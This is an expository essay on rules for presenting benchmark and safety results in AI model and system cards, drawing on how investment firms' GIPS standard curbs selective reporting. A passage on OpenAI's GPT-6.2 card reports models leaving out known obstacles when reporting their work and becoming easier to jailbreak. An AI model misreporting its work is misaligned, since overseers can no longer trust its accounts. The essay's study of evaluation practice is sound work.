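# Rules for presenting capability and safety claims in model cards and system cards

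## What model cards and system cards report, and what they leave to the developer's choice

A model card describes an AI model, its intended uses and its test results. A system card is a longer report, usually issued with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), that also covers safety tests, the safeguards around the model and the decision to release it. People in the field often call either one a card. The model's developer writes the card, runs most of the tests in it and chooses which results to include.

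### From two pages to three hundred

The model card began at Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. They were concerned that models were less accurate for some groups than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure hides such differences, so Mitchell and colleagues asked for results broken down by age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of these. Their template had nine sections, from basic details and intended use through metrics, test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. They filled in two examples, one for a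 smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments.

The sections of the model card template are suggestions, which developers can tailor to the model and the audience, and developers don't have to reveal private information or proprietary training methods. The template asks which datasets and metrics the developer chose and why, but it has no entry for tests that the developer ran and then left out. This gap matters little for a smile detector, which has one job and a few obvious tests. It matters more for a general-purpose model, because developers may run a single one through hundreds of benchmarks (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025, *Eval Factsheets*).

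The system card came a few years later. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed the name in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022) for a document that covers a whole product, including its components, how they interact and how they use people's data. An early example covered how Instagram ranks posts, according to *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*. OpenAI used the term for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed, according to Promptfoo's *system cards go hard*.

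These documents then grew much longer. Workroom Productions (2026) found six pages of assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 2026, is more than 300 pages long. It includes chapters on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards, the model's honesty and alignment, and the model's welfare, followed by more than fifty pages of capability benchmarks. Very little of the 2019 template is recognisable in it, but the older kind of document is still used for narrow tools. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a "model card" for an image classifier among its system cards.

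### How a coding score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, a benchmark might contain 200 coding tasks. In each, the model receives a software project and a bug report, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. A run is one execution of the benchmark on one version of the model under one set of conditions. The card will show a single percentage, and the developer makes at least six choices in producing it.

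The developer first chooses which version of the model to evaluate. Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and our developer tests two late ones. The checkpoint that customers will get solves 114 tasks, or 57%. The other is slightly better at code and solves 120, or 60%, so the developer continues with that one. Anthropic's June card states that its figures come from the final versions unless it notes otherwise. Safeguards can also change the score. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same trained model, but Fable has filters that pass risky requests to an older model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos scored 88% and Fable 84.3%.

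The developer also chooses which tasks to count. Suppose it judges 20 of the 200 tasks faulty and drops them. The model had solved only three of those, so its score rises to 117 out of 180, or 65%. Dropping faulty tasks is often right. Anthropic removed 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because even the original program did poorly on the hidden tests. It reported both the number of tasks removed and the reason. Without both, a reader cannot tell whether a developer removed tasks to fix the benchmark or to raise the score.

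The model also needs a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test. A better scaffold raises the imaginary score to 126 tasks, or 70%. Real differences can be smaller and still matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when the leaderboard's maintainers ran it with one harness, 83% when Anthropic ran the same configuration on its own machines, and 83.4% with OpenAI's own harness. Two set-ups that were meant to be identical therefore differed by two points, which is more than the 1.5-point lead Mythos 5 has over GPT-5.5 on a physics benchmark elsewhere in the same card.

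Next the developer rewrites the prompt and lets the model reason for longer, which brings the total to 135 tasks, or 75%. Trying to get a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it also includes giving the model tools, extra attempts and additional training for the test. Its effect varies a good deal. Anthropic ran most of its capability tests at the highest effort setting, but on the 2026 US mathematics olympiad, higher settings raised Mythos 5's score only from 98.3% at low effort to 99.8%.

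The number of attempts can change a score more than any of this, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. The strictest common measure, pass@1, is the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, often averaged over several trials. In this example, it is the 75%. If the developer instead allows five attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the score becomes 153 out of 180, or 85%. For questions with short answers, the developer can also take a majority vote by running the model many times and scoring its most common answer. Anthropic mostly reports averages over five trials.

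Finally, developers choose which benchmarks to report and which scores to show beside their own. A developer might present its 85% next to a rival's score that the rival obtained by its own method. Anthropic discloses that it takes most competitors' figures from the competitors' publications or public leaderboards. It also plans to stop reporting GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a decision it made without outside input. Its reason is sensible, since its models now score so high (94.1% for Mythos 5) that the test no longer separates them.

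### Selective reporting and three other faults

Both 57% and 85% are accurate, but a developer that publishes only the 85% is reporting selectively. Selective reporting means publishing the favourable results and leaving out the others, even if each published number is accurate. It misleads readers who assume that the published run is typical of all the runs. Publishing the 85% with its conditions, next to the lower figures, would not be selective.

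Chance alone can produce the effect, even without a clever scaffold. Suppose a developer runs the same test ten times, and the scores scatter around 75% with a standard deviation of two points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 78%. A developer that reports only its best run therefore gains about three points without improving anything, and the gain grows with the number of runs.

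A capability claim is a statement that a model can do something, so a high score is favourable to the developer. A safety claim is a statement that a model lacks a dangerous ability, behaves well or has adequate safeguards, so the favourable score may be a low one.

Faults other than selective reporting can also make a printed number misleading, and they need different remedies. A number is fabricated if no run produced it. In contamination, the run and the score are real, but the model saw the tasks or their answers during training, so the score overstates what it can do on new ones. A test is invalid if it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure, for example if a useless repair can pass its hidden tests. Bordes and colleagues also treat contamination and validity as separate problems. Requiring developers to print every run would expose selective reporting but do very little about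 the other faults, since the scores from a contaminated benchmark would still be inflated even if all of them were reported.

### The cards of 2026

Outsiders cannot count the runs a company left out, but they can examine how much the cards contain and how closely they resemble one another.

In September, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, totalling about 476,000 words, for *Model cards...collect 'em all?* in the newsletter Free Systems. The system cards average about 30,700 words, but the average over all 22 documents is under 22,000, presumably because the plain model cards are shorter. Length did not make the models easier to compare. Some cards consist largely of capability benchmarks, while others give far more space to safety tests, behaviour or the release decision. Some report dozens of quantitative tests and some only a handful. When two developers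 reported the same benchmark, they might have used different subsets of tasks, different scaffolds or different amounts of reasoning, the choices that raised the imaginary score from 60% to 75%.

Some major models have been released with almost no documentation. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok with an extensive card. Coverage has since become fairly broad. Free Systems' *Model Cards* index now covers 28 models from nine developers, including the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

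The two newest cards, both from November, include unfavorable results. Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), summarizes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. The two new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and OpenAI found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). OpenAI would have omitted both results if it had wanted the card to serve only as an advertisement, but readers still can't tell whether it omitted other unfavorable results.

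Developers also make claims outside the card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, deals mostly with safety, alignment and dangerous capabilities. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the headline scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning games, and described the model as "our most aligned model". Rules that applied only to documents titled "card" would not cover the numbers that most people see. Cards also change after publication. Six days after the Astra card came out, OpenAI revised its alignment section and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

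*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of missing detail, covering about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. The study used structured records from a community database, so a setting mentioned only in the running text of a card could count as missing, and the zero probably understates what developers disclose. This limitation doesn't affect the finding that only one party had reported any result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, which left readers with nothing to compare it with. Where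 several organisations had reported on the same metric, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

### What a presentation standard is

A presentation standard sets rules for what a report of results must include and disclose, but not for how good the results must be. Investment firms have worked for decades under one such standard, the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), which exists largely to stop managers from showing only their best accounts.

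A reporting rule differs from a measurement standard, which fixes how to carry out a test, including its tasks, prompts and scoring. Bordes and colleagues explain that HELM, a suite of language-model tests, standardises how to conduct certain evaluations, while their own questionnaire standardises how to describe any evaluation, including HELM. The difference matters in practice because benchmarks go out of date quickly. A rule that named GPQA Diamond would already be obsolete, but a rule requiring developers to report all their runs on whatever benchmark they cite would still apply.

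A safety threshold ties a result to a decision. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own framework, and released the model with stronger safeguards. A presentation standard could require a developer to state what result would cross a threshold, though it would not address whether releasing the model was wise. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not crossed the company's upper threshold for biological risk, but complained that readers could not tell what score would have crossed it.

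Researchers have drawn up several formats for describing AI tests, all of them voluntary. Reuel and colleagues designed theirs so that a partly completed record is still useful, and they observe that developers have not widely adopted documentation that someone must fill in by hand. A voluntary format helps developers who want to be open, but it can't stop others from publishing only the 85% figure.

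Whoever drafts a binding standard has to decide what our imaginary developer must print beside that figure, and the decision breaks up into smaller ones:

- Which tests and runs must the report include, and does a quick trial during development count as a run?
- Must the results belong to the model that customers actually get, with its safeguards on?
- How much must the developer disclose about prompts, scaffolds, attempts and computing effort?
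- What changes when the claim concerns safety, and a weak attempt at elicitation gives the better-looking score?
- Who checks the report, and could a checker find a run that the developer never mentioned?
- What happens to a developer that falsely claims to have followed the rules?
- And what would oblige a company to follow them in the first place: law, customers or its competitors?

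## How investment managers came to report all their accounts

An investment manager for pension funds usually runs a separate account for each client. Returns differ between accounts even when the manager follows the same strategy in all of them, because clients join at different times, forbid different investments and withdraw money when they need it. Until the late 1980s, no standard specified which of these returns managers should show a prospective client. Managers could therefore choose which true figure to present, much like the imaginary developer who can truthfully report anything from 57% to 85%.

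### What managers left out

Companies with pension plans typically picked new investment managers from those who had beaten the median over the previous three to five years, according to *The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry* (Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992). Most managers of share portfolios promised to beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by two to four percentage points a year. But the average fund in the study earned 17.7% a year from 1983 to 1989, while the index earned 19%. The paper also notes that managers controlled some of the information their clients saw and could manipulate it.

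The simplest way for a manager to make results look better was to present one top-performing account as representative of the rest. Some firms also left their worst-performing accounts out of their history. Advisor.ca's *CFA Institute pushes for harmonized performance standards* mentions both practices. The Los Angeles Times' *Guidelines Help Evaluate Money Managers*, published in 1993, describes two others. A manager with three good years after five terrible ones could report only the three. Other managers mixed simulated results with real ones, so a five-year-old firm might advertise a twenty-year record that was mostly a calculation of how its method would have performed. The article reported that most experts thought outright misrepresentation was rare and considered firms' inconsistent methods of calculating average returns a far bigger problem.

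### From a committee of five to a global standard

In 1986 the Financial Analysts Federation, a professional body, set up a committee of five to write rules for presenting investment returns. Claude Rosenberg, who had founded a money management firm in San Francisco, chaired the committee, and most of the other members also came from money management. They published their standards in the *Financial Analysts Journal* in the autumn of 1987.

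Accounts of their motives differ. Rosenberg told Duffy (2000), in *Pack a passport*, that earlier managers had not been "necessarily dishonest" and that the committee wanted managers to report to others as they would have others report to them. CFA Institute, the federation's successor, wrote in its magazine in 2007 that misuse of performance figures had led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, to consider taking action, and that the federation wrote its own rules rather than wait. The dates fit this second account well, since the SEC's staff had already set out disclosures for performance advertising in an October 1986 letter to a firm called Clover Capital Management. Both motives may have played a part, but a drafter of AI rules could hope to reproduce only the threat of regulation.

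The federation merged with another body in 1990 to form the Association for Investment Management and Research (AIMR), which later became CFA Institute. A second committee revised the rules, which took effect on January 1, 1993. The foreword to AIMR's *Performance Presentation Standards* (1993) says that their development had "not been free of controversy".

Banks complained most about the cost. Their trust departments had thousands of accounts, many of them small and inactive, and bankers expected great difficulty in including them all in averages. AIMR gave them an extra year. It also let firms claim compliance from 1993 onwards without recalculating their earlier results, as long as they disclosed which years did not comply and how. Managers also argued about whether large accounts should count for more than small ones. Charles Brandes, a manager in San Diego, objected to the emphasis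 on average returns because clients also needed to know how much risk a manager had taken. AIMR officials told the Los Angeles Times that the organization had no means of enforcing the standards. Members had to tell their employers about the standards and encourage them to comply, but could not force them to.

The new rules did not immediately standardize reporting. In 1995 the American accountants' institute (AICPA) described a "growing divergence" in how managers had presented results over the previous five years. Its *Notice to Practitioners* (1995) listed several sets of criteria then in use. AIMR required ten years of results, the SEC required five from the funds it registered, and the commodity futures regulator required three.

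Other countries had their own rules or none, which was awkward for firms that wanted clients abroad. In 1995, AIMR sponsored a committee to write an international version, and the first edition of GIPS appeared in April 1999. GIPS replaced the American rules and other national versions in 2006, nineteen years after Rosenberg's committee published its proposal. The current edition dates from 2020.

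### How the rules close each other's gaps

CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) requires every actual, fee-paying, discretionary account to belong to at least one composite. A composite is a group of accounts that a firm manages with the same strategy, and the firm must show their combined return. "Actual" excludes simulations, and "discretionary" means that the manager is free to carry out the intended strategy. A firm defines its composites by mandate, objective or strategy, and each must include every account that fits the definition. This rule prevents a manager from choosing one account to represent the others.

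A firm could get round this rule by applying it only to its best strategy, so GIPS requires compliance across the whole firm. A firm that breaks one requirement can't describe itself as compliant "except for" that one.

A firm could also wait for unhappy clients to leave and then calculate its past returns from only the accounts that remained. GIPS therefore requires firms to keep a closed account in the historical record up to the last full period in which they managed it. A firm also cannot move a struggling account into a different composite unless the client has changed the account's mandate or the firm has good reason to redefine the composite. Even then, the account's past results stay in the original composite.

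A firm can also flatter its record by choosing which years to show. To prevent this, AIMR introduced a requirement that firms show each year's return separately. Under GIPS, a firm must start with at least five years of returns, or the composite's whole life if it is shorter, and then add a year at a time until the record reaches ten years. It can't join simulated past returns to real ones.

A firm could still close a whole composite that has done badly. To prevent the firm from hiding it, GIPS requires a complete list of composites, which must include closed ones for at least five years after they close. A prospective client can ask for the list and then for the report on any composite on it. The firm must also make every reasonable effort to give a composite report to each prospective client, and can't choose who gets one.

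A client doesn't automatically receive the results of every account. A pension fund looking for a bond manager will normally see a report on bonds, and has to ask for the results of the firm's share portfolios. The rules ensure that every qualifying account is included in at least one set of results and that the client can find out which. Further rules cover fees, comparison indices and what happens to a record when managers change firms, and a firm may pay an independent verifier to check its procedures.

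### Five accounts and three honest numbers

Suppose a firm manages five accounts using the same strategy. No client adds or withdraws money during the year, but the fifth loses 11% and leaves at year-end.

| Account | Value at start | Return | Gain or loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $10m | 18% | $1.80m |
| B | $20m | 9% | $1.80m |
| C | $30m | 4% | $1.20m |
| D | $25m | −2% | −$0.50m |
| E (leaves) | $15m | −11% | −$1.65m |
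| Total | $100m | 2.65% | $2.65m |

A manager in the early 1980s could present account A as representative and report 18%. A more scrupulous manager might average the accounts of all current clients, A to D, which started with $85m and gained $4.3m, for a combined return of 5.1%. The composite also includes the client who left, which brings the total to a gain of $2.65m on $100m, or 2.65%. All three numbers are correct, but only the last shows a prospective client what the firm's clients as a group earned that year.

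The average also depends on how large and small accounts are weighted. If each account counts equally, the average is 3.6%, because the smallest account did best and counts as much as the largest. AIMR required firms to weight accounts by size and recommended that they also show the equal-weighted average. GIPS also requires firms to weight accounts by size or do an equivalent calculation on the pooled money.

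The composite also doesn't show how much clients' results varied. No client earned 2.65%, and their results ranged from a gain of 18% to a loss of 11%. AIMR recommended showing this spread, which partly answers Brandes's complaint that an average is a poor guide to a manager.

### Where managers still have a choice

The firm defines its strategies and decides when a client's restrictions leave it too little freedom for an account to count as discretionary. AIMR gave the example of clients who refused to invest in companies with business in South Africa. A manager could comply by excluding these accounts because the restriction changed what they held, by putting several of them in a separate composite, or by including them with the rest if their holdings were much the same.

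These decisions can change the result a good deal. If client E had banned a few industries, and the firm had judged that the ban interfered with its strategy, the composite would exclude E and return 5.1%, the same as the survivors' figure. A firm may also set a minimum account size, and a minimum of $20m would exclude accounts A and E and make the return 3.3%. If A and B held mostly small companies and the others mostly large ones, the firm could define two composites, one with a return of 12% and the other with a loss of 1.4%, and advertise only the first. The second would still be on the firm's list of composites, which anyone could ask to see.

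GIPS limits this freedom mainly through timing. A firm can't apply a new definition or a new minimum size to past years, so it has to choose before it knows how the accounts will do. The protection is weaker when a firm first claims compliance, because it has to build composites for up to five past years from accounts whose results it already knows. *Global Investment Performance Standards* (Shashoua, 2026) cites a survey finding that 60% of firms with more than $10 billion in assets use minimum sizes.

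Another gap is that firms can choose whether their composites include accounts that pay no fees. A firm could therefore try ten strategies with its own money, offer clients the two that did well and never put the other eight in a composite. Anyone drafting AI rules should take the most care when copying this part of GIPS, because developers run many trial tests that customers never see.

### Who complies, and what difference it made

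At the end of 2023, 1,778 organisations claimed compliance with GIPS, 1,355 of them in the United States, according to CFA Institute's *GIPS Compliance by the Numbers* (2024). They included all of the world's 25 largest asset managers and 85 of the largest 100. This is wide adoption for a voluntary standard, but the count includes managers that comply for only some of their assets. GIPS lets a subsidiary or division count as the "firm" if it presents itself to the public as a separate business, so compliance "across the whole firm" may cover only part of a large financial group.

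The number of firms claiming compliance has changed little in recent years. It was about 1,600 in 2017, according to CFA Institute's *Are There Benefits to Being Compliant with the GIPS Standards?* (2017), and more than 1,600 in March 2026, according to Shashoua. Many managers of hedge funds, private equity and other alternative investments still don't claim compliance. Sean Gilligan, a compliance consultant who sits on a GIPS technical committee, told Shashoua that these managers don't want to comply unless they have to. Their clients don't want to insist on it, because that would limit which managers they could hire.

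Clients of traditional managers say they insist on GIPS compliance. In ACA's *The Value of GIPS Compliance* (2018), three out of four investors and consultants said they excluded managers who didn't claim compliance from some or all of their searches. ACA sells compliance services, and "some or all" covers a wide range of behaviour. Still, the result is consistent with adoption, which is nearly universal among managers whose clients ask for compliance and patchy among the rest.

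Research on what GIPS changed is thin. The available studies don't compare what firms reported before and after adopting it, or track the money they attracted, which would be the most direct tests. *GIPS and Hedge Funds* (Foster, Pyles and Ngo, 2021) compared compliant hedge funds with non-compliant ones. The compliant funds, a minority, tended to be smaller, with less experienced managers and lower performance fees, and their past returns were not significantly different. The researchers concluded that compliance works as a certificate for funds that need to win trust. That is plausible, but the funds chose whether to comply, so the comparison can't show that complying lowered their fees or brought in clients.

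Investment consulting, a related business that had no such standard, provides better evidence. Consultants advise pension funds on which managers to hire, and they advertise how well their recommendations have done. *Virtual Reality?* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of three large consultants from 2006 to 2015, obtained through the UK's financial regulator. On average, the consultants claimed that their recommended products had beaten their benchmarks by 1.73% a year. Compared with other products in the same narrow category, the same products had done 0.20% a year worse, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

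The consultants could improve their results without inventing any numbers. All three compared their picks with a market index, which the average institutional product also beat before fees. This choice improved their results by between 0.61 and 1.55 percentage points. Including simulated returns, and returns that managers had added to a database after the event, raised the results by another 0.29 points on average. One consultant counted only managers that had kept its top rating for a fixed period, typically five years, so its five-year assessment would leave out a manager it had downgraded after four years and nine months. Two consultants also left out some products and whole categories, for reasons the researchers found largely arbitrary.

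GIPS bars managers from several of these practices, so the study gives a fair idea of how far selective reporting can go when no rule forbids it. The study doesn't prove that a rule would have stopped it. Britain's competition authority evidently thought a rule would help. It approved a version of GIPS that fiduciary managers, who make investment decisions on behalf of pension schemes, must use when they seek new pension clients in the UK (CFA Institute, 2019).

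The study drew its returns from a commercial database to which managers report voluntarily. About 42% of those returns dated from before the product had joined the database, and managers are more likely to supply a past record when it is good. Lakonishok and colleagues had found the same bias in a database from the 1980s, which firms wanted to join after a run of good years. This form of selection persists even though institutional managers, according to Cookson and colleagues, now generally follow GIPS. A manager can produce a complete GIPS report and still supply a flattering record to a database, just as a developer can publish a careful system card and still show only the best scores on its launch page.

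### The argument for copying it

The case for a similar standard in AI rests on an analogy, which is easier to judge when its premises stand separately:

1. AI developers obtain many results and choose which to publish, as managers did in the 1980s, and readers can't see the rest.
2. Customers, investors and governments rely on the published results, so the choice can mislead them.
3. A developer can list all the results that a report ought to cover, as a firm can list its accounts.
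4. The results share a common unit, so that a developer can combine them into a fair summary.
5. Outside prices and records anchor the figures, so that a developer can't easily invent a result or lose one.
6. Somebody can make developers comply and can punish those who falsely claim that they do.

If all six hold, a rule of completeness should reduce selective reporting in AI, as it presumably did in investment. The strongest part of the argument is that both fields began with a similar problem. Developers have at least as much choice over which results to report as managers had, and a buyer who compares two models by their headline scores is doing roughly what a pension fund did when it compared two managers' returns. Whether anyone can list the relevant results depends on what counts as a run, and enforcement is a large, separate subject. The common unit and the outside anchors can be checked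 directly against the investment rules, and neither transfers well to AI.

### Returns add up and scores do not

The composite in the example is meaningful because a dollar gained in account A is worth the same as a dollar gained in account C. Together, the five accounts grew from $100m to $102.65m, regardless of which shares each held. The weights aren't arbitrary, because they are the amounts that clients entrusted to the firm.

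Benchmark scores are also percentages, but of different things. Suppose the developer's model that solved 135 of 180 coding tasks, or 75%, also answers 90% of a science quiz correctly. Pooling all the answers gives 87.7% if the quiz has 1,000 questions and 80.4% if it has 100. The seven-point difference comes entirely from the length of the quiz. Giving the two tests equal weight produces 82.5%, but this is no better justified, because nobody knows how many science questions should count as much as one coding task.

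Even two scores on the same benchmark may not belong in the same average. The imaginary developer's model scored 75% with one attempt and 85% with five, and the average, 80%, describes neither way of using it. Scores from repeated runs under identical conditions do make a good composite, and requiring developers to report their average would remove the gain from picking the luckiest run.

The investment rules also rely less on a common unit than they first appear to. A return of 18% on borrowed money is not equivalent to 18% without borrowing, and AIMR required managers to disclose how much they had borrowed. It also advised firms with several products against combining all their accounts into one composite, because the result was unlikely to be meaningful. Firms combine accounts only within a strategy, and across strategies they just have to keep a complete list. An AI standard could similarly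 require an average over repeated runs and a list of all the benchmarks and test conditions, without requiring an overall score.

The long record is harder to imitate. Readers can compare an investment return from 2016 with one from 2026, but few AI benchmarks stay useful for anything close to ten years. Developers retire tests that have become too easy, as Anthropic plans to do with GPQA Diamond, and when they drop faulty tasks from a test, its old and new scores are no longer strictly comparable. A rule requiring ten years of results on one test would fail almost immediately. The rule about closed composites would be a better one to copy, since a developer could list each benchmark it had dropped for some years afterwards, with the last score and the reason for dropping it.

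### Who else has a record of the result

GIPS depends on accurate inputs, and much of the input comes from outside the firm. On the last day of the year, an exchange publishes a closing price for each listed share, which every manager holding the share can use. CFA Institute recommends that firms use quoted prices in active markets where they exist, and their own assumptions only when nothing better is available. A custodian, usually a bank, normally holds the client's investments and keeps its own record of them. The client also gets statements, so client E in the example knows that the account existed and that it lost 11%.

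An outsider can use closing prices to check that a reported return is accurate. Account records are more important for catching selective reporting, because the custodian and the client can use them to show that the firm has left an account out.

AI has no equivalent of a closing price on which everyone agrees, but it has a partial substitute. Once a model is on sale, anyone with enough money can run a public benchmark on it and compare the result with the developer's. These results can vary, as GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench did depending on who ran the test and with what software. Outsiders also can't repeat tests on versions the developer never released or on questions it keeps private. Nearly all the published results that Reuel and colleagues examined had no second party's figure to compare them with.

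Model testing has almost no equivalent of the custodian. A developer typically runs a test with its own staff and keeps the logs itself. If it leaves a bad run out of the card, no client has lost money on that run and no bank statement shows it. An outsider who repeats the published test may find that 85% was too high, but will not find the omitted runs. A cloud company that rents out the computers might have a record that some work took place, but it would not know that the work was a test or what the score was.

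AI results are therefore more like buildings and private companies than listed shares. Investment firms find such assets the hardest to value because no exchange supplies a price. GIPS requires property in open-ended funds to be valued at least once a year by a qualified outside professional whose fee does not depend on the result. The accountants' institute wanted the auditor's report to warn readers when a manager had estimated a significant part of the values itself. An AI standard could require outside re-testing on similar terms, which would help with the accuracy of the published scores. To catch omitted scores, it would have to create a record like the one an investment custodian keeps, for instance by requiring developers to register each test with an outside body before they run it.

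## Which tests and runs must be included

Before a release, a developer might test ten versions of a model on forty benchmarks, five times each, and publish only forty of the 2,000 scores in the card. The developer has then chosen among benchmarks, model versions and repeated runs. An inclusion rule specifies which scores must appear, and it works only if the selection doesn't depend on how good the scores are. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) meet this condition by assigning each account to a composite, a group of accounts reported together, based on its strategy and regardless of its return.

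Tests and runs need different inclusion rules, because a low score on an extra benchmark gives a buyer new information about the model, while a low score in one of ten identical runs is mostly noise.

### Choosing among benchmarks

Suppose two models are equally good, so that chance alone decides which scores higher on each of forty benchmarks. Each will lead on about twenty, so either developer can publish a table of fifteen accurate benchmark results in which its own model wins every row.

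In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark named in the main announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Twenty-seven of the releases named no benchmarks. The other 112 named 231 different benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in the announcement of a single model. Even the most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in under half of the releases, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. A buyer comparing two companies' models would often find few benchmarks reported for both.

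Developers also presented the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities. LiveCodeBench was built to test coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of the ability to act as an agent. Thirty-six of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a company that used them to score its own model.

The variety in reported tests makes it easy to hide a bad result, because a missing test doesn't stand out. It would if every developer customarily reported the same twenty tests. These findings don't prove that anyone hid a result, though. The study covers announcements, not model cards, which usually contain more tests, and some of the variety exists because an image generator and a mathematics model need different benchmarks.

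A compulsory common list of benchmarks would soon become outdated, though. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks in use in 2025 were at most about three years old. It seems better to let developers pick their benchmarks and require them to list everything they ran.

### Choosing among variants

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of the votes between them.

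Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies were testing many variants there in private and publishing only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Adding the separate leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers identified the variants by asking each anonymous model who had made it, so some attributions may be wrong. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company with 27 variants then made one model public in second place. (The version that earned the rank was not the one Meta released.)

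To measure how much private testing can raise a published score, Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose variants had an average score of 1,200. Picking the best of 20 raised the published score by about 50 points. A summary in the paper gives about 100 points from ten variants, a figure apparently left over from an earlier simulation. They also entered one model twice on the real leaderboard under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

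LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the twin entries overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, identical entries would differ by 12 points on average. But Singh and colleagues knew that the twins were identical. They objected that a company can keep whichever score is higher by chance, and LMArena's point about noise supports that objection.

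LMArena also ran a simulation and found a gain of only about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Its variants were identical, so the gain came entirely from luck, while the variants of Singh and colleagues also differed in real ability. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operator's side, objects to combining gains from luck and ability, because benchmarks are supposed to help companies find their best models and only the gain from luck is misleading.

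This is mostly right, but a variant can be better at the test without being better at much else. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the leaderboard, the win rate against a fixed rival rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the most. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena was defending its product and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models there.

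LMArena's best argument is that a released model keeps collecting votes, so the effect of early luck on its score shrinks. Ordinary benchmark scores aren't corrected this way, because developers publish them once without updating them.

Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps at three. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, adopts part of this proposal. Once a public model's test begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Companies may still test unreleased variants and withdraw them. If they later release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

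### The gain from picking the best run

Luck is easiest to measure when a developer runs the same model on the same benchmark several times. Suppose the runs are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected value of the best of n runs is then μ + σ·c(n), where

c(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The formula weighs each possible score x by the chance that one run lands there and the other n − 1 land below it. If σ is one percentage point, c(n) is also the gain in points:

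| Number of runs | Expected gain of the best over the average, in points |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Picking the best of five runs yields nearly half the gain of picking the best of a hundred, so a developer can benefit by hiding only a few runs. The gains would be smaller if the runs were positively correlated, or if the score were so close to 100% that it had little room to rise. They would be larger if unusually good runs were more common than the normal distribution implies.

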